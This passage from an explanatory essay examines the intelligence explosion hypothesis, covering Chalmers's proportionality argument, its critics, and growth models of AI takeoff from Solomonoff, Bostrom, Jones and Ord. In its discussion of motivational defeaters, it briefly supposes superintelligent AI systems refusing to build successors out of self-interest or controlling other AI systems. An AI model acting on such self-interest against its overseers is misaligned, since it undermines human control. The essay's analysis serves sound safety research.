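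Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, questions the support for line 3. A fixed step, repeated often enough, passes any ordinary number, but he argues that this fact about numbers shows nothing about intelligence. He imagines a master designer that spends eternity making machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. To allow for such cases, Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, numbers that continue beyond all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 will never reach ω.

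Chalmers suggests excluding this by treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. That works if intelligence has a scale on which multiples make sense.

### Whether delta is a difference or a ratio

Chalmers treats δ as a difference when he first sets out the induction and again in the 2012 reply, but as a ratio in the version of the argument that replaces intelligence with other capacities.

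Suppose every system can build one that scores 10 points higher than itself. A system at 100 can build one at 110, and a system at 200 can build one at 210. An extra 100 points in the designer brings an extra 100 points in the product, so the proportionality thesis holds for differences. But the thesis fails for ratios, because the second designer is twice as intelligent as the first while its product is only about 1.91 times as intelligent as the first one's.

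If δ is a difference of 10 points, the series runs 100, 110, 120, 130, and the percentage gain keeps shrinking, from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. If δ is a ratio of 1.1, the series runs 100, 110, 121, 133.1, and the gain in points keeps growing. Both series eventually pass any finite level, but the second takes far fewer generations to reach high levels.

The table shows how many generations each of four growth patterns needs to reach AI++, starting from the most intelligent human at 100. With a mouse at 10, there are three possible thresholds. AI++ would need to reach 190 to exceed the most intelligent human by the same difference as that human exceeds a mouse, 1,000 to exceed that human by the same ratio, and 10,000 to have a hundred times human intelligence.

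| Gains in successive generations | To reach 190 | To reach 1,000 | To reach 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 7 | 25 | 49 | None |
| 10 points every time | 9 | 90 | 990 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by n) | About 370 | About 6 billion | About 6 × 10¹⁹ | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halving) | Never | Never | Never | About 121 |

The halving gains are Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. Compounded, they add up to about 21%, so the series produces AI+ and never gets near AI++. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes the same point with a series in which each change is half the one before. A system like that could improve itself an infinite number of times without ever getting beyond double its original intelligence. (This assumes that the first change is no more than half the starting level.)

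If the nth generation is more intelligent than the one before it by 10% divided by n, intelligence will eventually pass any given level. But doubling it takes about 620 generations, and a hundredfold increase would take almost two trillion years, even at one generation a second. Showing that intelligence has no upper limit is therefore not enough to defend the claim that it will explode.

But shrinking percentage gains don't rule out an explosion either, because the outcome depends on how fast they shrink. If each generation adds 10 points to a starting level of 100, the percentage gains also fall towards zero, and the hundredth is only about 0.9%. The level still increases a hundredfold in 990 generations, which might be manageable for machines that work quickly.

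As in the version about programming ability, Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only within one type of system and only until superintelligence is reached. If gains stayed at 10% for 49 generations and then stopped, his conclusion would still be true. An opponent therefore has to argue that the gains shrink early, not just eventually.

### McDermott's objection

McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". His arithmetic is right, since increases that halve each time add up to a finite total.

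Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ. Each system in the series has to be at least δ more intelligent than the last, so the steps can't shrink below δ. If AI₁ is 10 points above its creator and the best machine it can build is only 5 points higher still, that machine doesn't count as AI₂ and the series ends at AI₁.

The reply rebuts the charge that line 3 is false, but it makes line 2 harder to defend, because line 2 now requires each system to build one that is better by at least the minimum step δ, rather than just better. Someone who expects diminishing returns will deny this. Chalmers accepts that people can question the premise, and says only that the arithmetic gives no reason to reject it.

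McDermott showed that one possible pattern of gains in intelligence would prevent superintelligence. Neither his argument nor Chalmers's definition establishes whether machines would follow that pattern.

McDermott's doubts about extending a method without limit also don't settle whether AI++ can be reached. Chalmers agreed that no single method was likely to lead all the way to AI++, but he expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing better ones. Progress could then continue even if each method had diminishing returns. But the systems would have to invent new methods often enough, and the claim that they will is close to the proportionality thesis itself.

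### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers only a short argument for the thesis. He thinks a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His example is Turing, who he says had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human, yet designed a computer when the average human designed nothing of importance.

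Thorstad regards the remark about breakthroughs as a restatement of the thesis, which leaves the Turing example as the only support for it. He makes two criticisms of the example.

Thorstad's first objection is that the example comes from a single moment. Most sceptics accept that small improvements in designers once led to large improvements in machines, but they deny that this will continue through many generations, and one observation can't show that it will. That moment was also favourable, because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and the later ones are deeper and warier.

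Thorstad's second criticism is that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers, so we can't conclude that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability. Chalmers could talk only about design ability, as his other version of the argument does, but the example would then have to show that slightly better designers build machines that are much better designers. Thorstad points out that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and that the gap between Turing and an average person doesn't look small.

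Chalmers's definitions strengthen this last point. He measures a system's capacity to create others by the best system it could create. If Turing could design a computer and his neighbour could design nothing of importance, the difference in their design capacities was large by definition, so the example can't show that a small difference in design capacity has large effects.

Both criticisms of the example are sound, but neither shows the thesis is false. The fishing comparison is a better reason for doubt. Walsh reports a similar idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called it the "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

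But research can speed up even while each advance becomes harder, as a reader points out in a comment on *Summary*, a forum post condensing Thorstad's paper. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that the machines can do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the machines' capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

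### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections to a singularity is that its defenders confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at doing it. People find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. He says raising your IQ is about as slow and painful now as it was a century ago. He also notes that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech and image recognition by 2016, but that the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people, not from better speech recognition.

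AI researchers use programming and mathematics to design learning algorithms, but not speech transcription, so progress in those two skills could start a feedback loop in a way that progress in speech recognition was never likely to. Walsh's distinction still matters for these skills, though. A system might write excellent code but be poor at deciding which experiments to run, in which case improving its programming would improve its successors less than proportionately.

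In Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander held that building a machine that can design other machines as well as it designs itself is much harder than Chalmers imagines, and that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. Aleksander didn't expect people to build machines that match humans at designing machines in the foreseeable future.

### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers repeats in his reply. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train people who taught better still. The result would be a "teaching explosion" that left today's education far behind.

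The parody has the same form as the original argument, but few people expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to produce a superteacher at all, since training ordinary teachers a bit better might not be enough. He also suggests that proportionality is doubtful for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and the limited capacity of the human brain may eventually lead to diminishing returns.

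Each fault matches a premise in the argument about machines. Producing the first superteacher corresponds to producing the first AI+, and the 10% claim corresponds to the proportionality thesis. The parody shows that Good's form of reasoning can't establish an explosion without evidence about the particular activity, though it doesn't refute Good. People have taught teachers for thousands of years, and the gains plainly haven't compounded at 10% a generation.

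The best reply is that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, whereas a machine designer can change the system's learning algorithm, size and hardware. So one cause of diminishing returns in teaching doesn't apply to machine design. Design could still have diminishing returns for other reasons, such as running out of easy improvements.

### A theorem about designers

Alexander has a more unusual argument, which he thinks counts against even a single round of improvement. He considers idealised machines that do nothing except list the facts they know, forever. A computer program can describe an ordinal, and he scores each machine by the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows such a program.

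Alexander then proves that if machine A knows machine B's program, and knows that everything B believes is true, A has a higher score than B. Roughly, A can use B's program to list every ordinal that B will ever recognise. Because A knows that B is never wrong, it knows that everything on the list is an ordinal. A can then describe the next ordinal after all of them, which B will never recognise.

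A designer presumably knows the program of the machine it designs, and would want the machine to have no false mathematical beliefs. If the designer succeeds and knows that it has, it scores higher than the machine on Alexander's measure of intelligence, so it hasn't designed its superior. Alexander adds that even people who reject this measure should accept a related result, that there can be no infinite series of machines in which each knows the next one's program and knows that the next one is truthful.

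The theorem is correct, but its conditions are hard to meet in practice. Developers who train a neural network have a complete record of its numerical settings, but they don't know that everything it believes is true. Alexander mentions another way around the theorem, in which two designers each write half of a machine and keep their half secret from the other. The machine may also learn things after it leaves the designer. Alexander replies that someone could tell the designer what the machine had observed, but the designer would then know more than when it built the machine, and the machine may still have surpassed that earlier designer.

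The measure is also far from ordinary intelligence, because it ignores speed and scores a machine on what it could work out about ordinals with unlimited time. A machine could be far better than its designers at physics without beating them on this measure. The result about infinite series doesn't depend on the measure, but it allows series of any finite length, and Chalmers's argument needs only a few dozen generations. Alexander concludes only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

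### Limits and hilltops

Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacles" for reasons why intelligence might not amplify itself even if everyone wanted it to. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the three. The other two, which would also block the extension premise, are that humans might be at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or that they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves.

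Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. McDermott himself had said it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. Chalmers goes further and says it would be surprising if the two levels were even close.

Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think human intelligence is the limit, but sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. The argument from coincidence makes a limit exactly at our level unlikely, but it doesn't show how far above us the limit is. A limit at twice our level wouldn't be much of a coincidence, and it would still rule out a hundredfold increase.

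According to Hutter, today's computers are so far from the physical limits of computation that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would produce something reasonably close to a true singularity, though engineering problems might stop the process well before then. However, a great deal more computation might bring only a little more intelligence.

Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have limits that arise from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. But that estimate comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that a bigger brain would have a higher limit. He also points out that no ordinary computer can solve some problems, and that others grow in difficulty faster than computers improve. These limits apply to humans too, and a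 machine can be far more intelligent than we are without solving every problem.

Whether humans can start the process is a separate question. Defenders of the singularity sometimes say that humans are special because we are the only creatures intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes what they need to prove, that we can design a machine good enough to begin the explosion. Chalmers thinks his arguments for the earlier premises give some reason to believe that we can build better programmers than ourselves.

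Machines might also get stuck below the highest possible level of intelligence. A designer who makes one small improvement after another can reach a design that any small change would make less intelligent, even if a very different design would be much more intelligent. Mathematicians call such a design a local maximum.

Chalmers thinks designs are less likely to get stuck at a local peak because they can vary in so many ways. An ordinary hill has only two dimensions to explore, but a stuck design has to be at a peak in every dimension at once. If the chance of being at a peak in any one dimension were a half, and the dimensions were independent, the chance of being at a peak in all of twenty would be about one in a million. Real design choices aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

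Designers can also do what Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". They can notice a distant but promising region of possible designs and go straight to it, without passing through the worse designs in between. Evolution can't do this, because each generation has to survive. An engineer can abandon a working design for a completely different one that looks better in theory, even if its first version performs badly.

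According to Awret, McDermott thought breakthroughs in hardware design were too discontinuous and unpredictable to justify assuming steady progress. This is a fair objection to expecting regular gains of 10%, but a weaker one to superintelligence itself, since one large leap could make up for many generations of small gains. Chalmers admits that some parts of the landscape may be impossible to reach by climbing or leaping, but thinks these methods can take machines far beyond ordinary human abilities.

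He also argues that if diminishing returns do set in, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have at least some of the effects of an explosion. The halving series ends with a machine 21% above the most intelligent human. Many such machines, all running much faster than a brain, could transform science even if none of them were AI++. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly argue that a weaker form of the singularity hypothesis is easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

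### What could stop machines that are able to improve

Even if intelligence can amplify itself, defeaters might prevent it from doing so. Besides war, Chalmers's circumstantial defeaters include an accident with nanotechnology and a disaster that the machines cause themselves. Resources might also run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature. Chalmers expects the energy supply to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks AI+ would find new ways to use energy. Greater intelligence could help find new sources of energy, but building power stations also takes materials and time, so a shortage might not end as quickly as it arose.

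Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Governments might use the law, money or military force to prevent AI+. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, either because humans designed them that way or because they realise that successors would not be in their interests. They might also stop other systems from building any.

Hutter agrees that unwillingness is the most likely defeater, though he doesn't think it very likely. He thinks it would be politically difficult to stop AI research, and even harder to stop the development of faster computers. He compares this with the slow progress of climate change talks. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

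Goertzel proposed using a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to block or delay a singularity until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that it would work. A nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone else would probably have built a more intelligent system that it couldn't restrain.

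Motivational defeaters could occur at many points. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and in the simplest version of the argument every system must be willing to build the next. If each had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would be only about 37%. But this assumes only one system per generation. If there were hundreds, one refusal would make little difference, because others could continue.

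Some defenders of the singularity say that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build more intelligent successors would make an explosion inevitable. Chalmers accepts that this may be true if the first AI+ has that desire. If an AI+ with that desire arrives later, other AI+ systems might already be able to control it. The outcome would then depend on what those systems wanted and how powerful they were, which he thinks is difficult to predict.

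Awret reports that two participants in the 2012 symposium, McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck, considered structural obstacles more likely than motivational ones. If Chalmers and Hutter are right that motives are the main obstacle, whether an explosion happens depends largely on what people and machines choose to do, but if the main obstacles are structural, progress may level off even if nobody tries to stop it.

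## How fast the growth would be

Chalmers's induction is over generations of AI systems, and it leaves open how long each generation takes. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That would be about four years at one generation a month, but almost five centuries at one a decade. Someone could therefore accept the proportionality thesis and expect AI++ to arrive eventually, but deny that it will arrive soon.

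Chalmers's amplification premise is that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, but he acknowledges that the conclusion of his induction leaves those words out. To restore them, he adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than ours, so the later steps will probably be much quicker than the step from humans to AI+. This argument applies only to time spent thinking, not to time spent waiting for new chips.

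Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years at one doubling every two years. Most models of an explosion therefore assume that the growth rate keeps rising.

### The speed explosion

The simplest argument for a rapid explosion concerns speed alone. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the work and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers are now twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

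2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. Chalmers quotes this version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky and traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

Chalmers then supposes that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. The timetable soon becomes hard to believe. AI++ takes seven generations on the lowest reading of the mouse comparison, which leaves the machines about 11 days to design and build the seventh. It takes 25 generations on the ratio reading, which leaves less than four seconds for the last.

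With a small change to the assumptions, the machines' speed never becomes infinite. Suppose each doubling at first takes 18 months of thinking and six months of waiting for a factory, and only the thinking speeds up. The first ten doublings then take about eight years. After that, the machines double their speed roughly every six months, which is very fast exponential growth.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a more detailed model, in which the number of artificial researchers grows as well:

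dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, spending adds researchers faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when the community is larger. With the constant 0.1733, that cost halves every four years while the community stays at its original size.

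The community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. If a year's spending at the starting prices would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, it becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the money, it takes a little over 21 years. Spending has a limited effect because falling prices eventually let even a small budget buy a lot.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations had the community growing to infinite size in about 11 years. He didn't take this literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. The doubtful part of his equations, he wrote, was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling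 exponentially. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In a 1996 mailing-list message, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's version, saying that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that he had meant the series of doublings to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human designers. But he thought the real process would be faster, because the series left out increases in intelligence. He expected a singularity between one hour and one year after someone built an intelligence with greater than human scientific ability.

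### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a more general framework, which covers improvements of any kind:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, defined as the inverse of how much it improves for a given amount of effort. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

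He uses it to ask how long a "takeoff" would last. The takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult in a developed country with access to the usual information and technology. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Chalmers's amplification premise instead starts with a machine more intelligent than any human, and it compares the result with individuals rather than with humanity as a whole.

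| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond carrying out plans made in advance |

Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable. He expects a promising system to attract more researchers and money at first, which raises the optimisation power applied from outside. Later the system may reach the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

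To get faster growth, Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Suppose that a constant amount of outside effort has been doubling a system's intelligence every 18 months. Going from 100 to 200 takes as much work as going from 200 to 400, so each point becomes easier to gain. Recalcitrance is then proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. If the system now begins to add effort of its own in proportion to I, growth speeds up sharply. Starting at the moment when the system contributes as much as the outsiders, the time it takes to multiply its intelligence by m is:

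18 × (1 − log₂(1 + 1/m)) months

The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the 18-month mark, when it becomes infinite.

Whether recalcitrance falls depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If the system's score were the logarithm of I, each doubling of I would add the same number of points for the same work, so recalcitrance would be constant. The score would still become infinite at 18 months, but because optimisation power would rise exponentially with the score. People who disagree about whether recalcitrance is falling can therefore settle little until they agree on a scale.

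### Would recalcitrance be low?

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human-level machine might be easy to improve. One is that the first machine might be a brain emulation. Building it would require difficult scanning technology, but improving it would mostly require software changes. Programmers could add neurons in some areas, simplify the code or scan more talented people. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would go far enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expects improvement to become harder again once programmers have made the easy changes.

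Another reason growth could be fast is that a system could quickly gain content, meaning knowledge. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but so fast that it masters the whole Library of Congress within weeks. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that the benefits have been limited. This reply isn't quite fair, because no single person has read the whole library, and a mind that had might notice connections that nobody else could.

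A comment on *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises a more serious problem. A machine would probably read most of the internet before it reached human level, so it wouldn't have a sudden supply of new knowledge when it got there. Language models have developed this way.

Bostrom's third source of easy gains is hardware. A project with human-level software could run more copies of it, or run it faster, by buying more computers. If the program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. Thorstad answers that decades of rapid progress in hardware have not produced astronomical gains in intelligence. But nobody had human-level software to copy during those decades, so they don't test Bostrom's claim. The better objection is again that developers would already have bought a lot of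 hardware before their software reached human level. Bostrom also concedes that a program that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up.

Bostrom also suggests that a single missing insight might hold AI back until someone finds it, and that the finished system might then jump from below human level to far above it. In another of his scenarios, a system has two parts, one that uses specialised methods and one that reasons generally. Improvements to the general part would have no visible effect until it overtook the specialised one, and then the whole system would suddenly start improving quickly. Thorstad calls these suggestions restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. Both scenarios are possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that they are likely.

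Bostrom and Thorstad disagree most sharply about how much effort past progress took. Bostrom says that doubling every 18 months with constant effort would be roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with progress in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware, meaning its resistance to improvement, was rising.

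Thorstad is right that the effort rose, but on Bostrom's definition it doesn't follow that recalcitrance rose too. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied transistor counts by about three million. Each percentage gain came to require 18 times as much effort, but a year's work added three million times as many transistors. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If intelligence grows as the logarithm of hardware, every doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, and recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold.

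Optimisation power may also not rise as Bostrom expects. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far away the crossover is. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, which is far too little feedback to notice. The notes also compare public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technology, and find surprisingly little relationship between them. AI can contribute more directly to its own development than a search engine can, since it can do the research itself. How much that helps depends on how much extra research effort speeds up progress.

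### The standard growth model

Economists have a model that makes this dependence explicit. Ord starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones (1995) for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In several recent models of AI it stands for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
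- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat or get in the way of each other's work.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

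Jones's model keeps λ at or below 1, but Solomonoff thought a large machine might do better. Human scientists share ideas slowly, in words, while every part of a machine could have rapid access to every other part. Ten times the computing power might therefore do much more than ten times the research.

If humans do the research and their number stays constant, growth is slower than exponential, because β is greater than zero. The result can change if AI does all the research. Research labour is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

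dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^p

where k = δ × C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r.) If the stock of chips stays fixed, k is a constant, and the shape of the growth depends only on p. Above 1, growth is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it is slower.

p is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than 1. If research labour doubles, progress at first speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. It then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old percentage rate once A has doubled r times. If r is above 1, each doubling of research labour therefore produces more than one doubling of efficiency. Each of those doublings doubles the labour again, so the loop accelerates.

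A worked example shows how much depends on a small difference in p. Suppose that k is 0.5 a year and that A starts at 1. When p is not exactly 1, the solution is:

A(t) = (1 − (p − 1) × k × t)^(−1/(p − 1))

For p = 1.2, this is 1/(1 − 0.1t)^5, which becomes infinite after 10 years. For p = 0.8, it is (1 + 0.1t)^5, which reaches 32 after 10 years and never becomes infinite.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
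|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |
| 20 | 243 | About 22,000 | – |

With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 15.5 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. With p = 0.8, the first takes almost 18 months and each later one takes 15% longer. After one year the two levels differ by only 5%, so researchers would need very precise early measurements to tell which path AI is on.

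Even the slower path brings a hundredfold increase in about 15 years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows for "soon after". A value of r below 1 therefore rules out an accelerating loop but not a very large increase, at least if the starting rate is as high as in this example.

The earlier models correspond to particular values of p. Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, has p = 2. The equation gives this value when λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom's case of falling recalcitrance also approaches p = 2 once the system does most of the work of improving itself, while his case of constant recalcitrance approaches p = 1.

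### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In this family of equations, all growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which came out in August 2026, Ord shows that this is a product of writing the growth rate as a power of A. He considers any rule dA/dt = f(A) and works out how long A takes to reach infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total is:

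∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth reaches a singularity if this total is finite. The total is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A × log(A), even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising forever in the second case. There, the level at time t is the starting level raised to the power e^t, which is finite at every date. From a starting level of 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three.

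Growth like this could occur if A were the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily slow growth below this range. He also warns that a growth rate that rises by ten percentage points a month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, never produces a singularity, though many people who saw those figures would infer that one was coming.

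### Generation time

Differential equations also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each new system improves on the last.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if a system's level A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead adds A² once a year, its level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which is far faster than exponential growth but always finite. A singularity is also impossible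 if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum above zero.

Ord's theorem covers generation times that change. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement it brings. Then:

A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

In words, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their improvements to A must add up to an infinite amount. Both conditions are necessary. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the improvements add up to a finite amount, A has a ceiling. Together the conditions are sufficient, because A then passes every finite level before the total time has elapsed.

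Ord gives an example on each side of the line:

- **No singularity.** Generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements are gigantic, but the times add up to infinity.
- **Singularity.** The nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. The improvements keep shrinking, but they still add up to infinity, while the times add up to a finite total.

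Growth without a singularity can be much more dangerous to the people living through it than growth with one, as these examples show. The first has no singularity, but if A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, A has 620 digits after little more than two years. In the second, A reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 90 years it has risen by only about 225.

Ord's result doesn't require AI research to come in separate generations, which matters because laboratories make improvements of many kinds all the time. He gets the same behaviour from a continuous equation in which progress at any time depends on the level of A some time earlier. A singularity is possible if that delay shrinks, but not if it is fixed.

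He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Different loops have very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but there is probably only so much to gain from this while the model itself stays the same. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, the course of events might look like this:

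1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth continues at a much higher exponential rate.
4. AI approaches some limit and levels off.

The limit in the last stage might be far below the highest possible intelligence, because of the kind of hardware or algorithm in use or because no data exist for training some skills. The results could be dangerous even if the second stage were short. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

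### What the models measure

None of these models forecasts that intelligence will become infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would fail near it, Chalmers expects physical limits to prevent it, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity will really become infinite. Defenders of singular growth claim only that its curve might fit well for a while. Even that could matter a great deal, because in the example with p = 1.2, A has already grown 100,000-fold a year before it would become infinite.

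Several of the models also leave out intelligence. When A stands for software efficiency, growth in A means that the same chips can do more research of the same quality, for instance by running more copies of a human-level researcher. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Modelling it doesn't require measuring intelligence, and he regards it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the bound holds only if AI can already do the research as well as people can, and there is still no model of how intelligence itself would grow.

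A large enough efficiency explosion could count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it would not clearly amount to AI++ under Chalmers's stipulations. It would provide an enormous workforce for designing AI++, but the argument that this workforce would succeed would still depend on the proportionality thesis.

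## Evidence on whether AI research can sustain an explosion

In Jones's growth model, if AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, progress speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1. Economists have estimated r from the history of software, and AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. But an explosion also requires r to stay above 1 for a long time, and Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect this.

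### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis, as he states it, needs very strong evidence. It requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, which he considers so unusual that the hypothesis starts with a low probability. As a caution, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and the projections he cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

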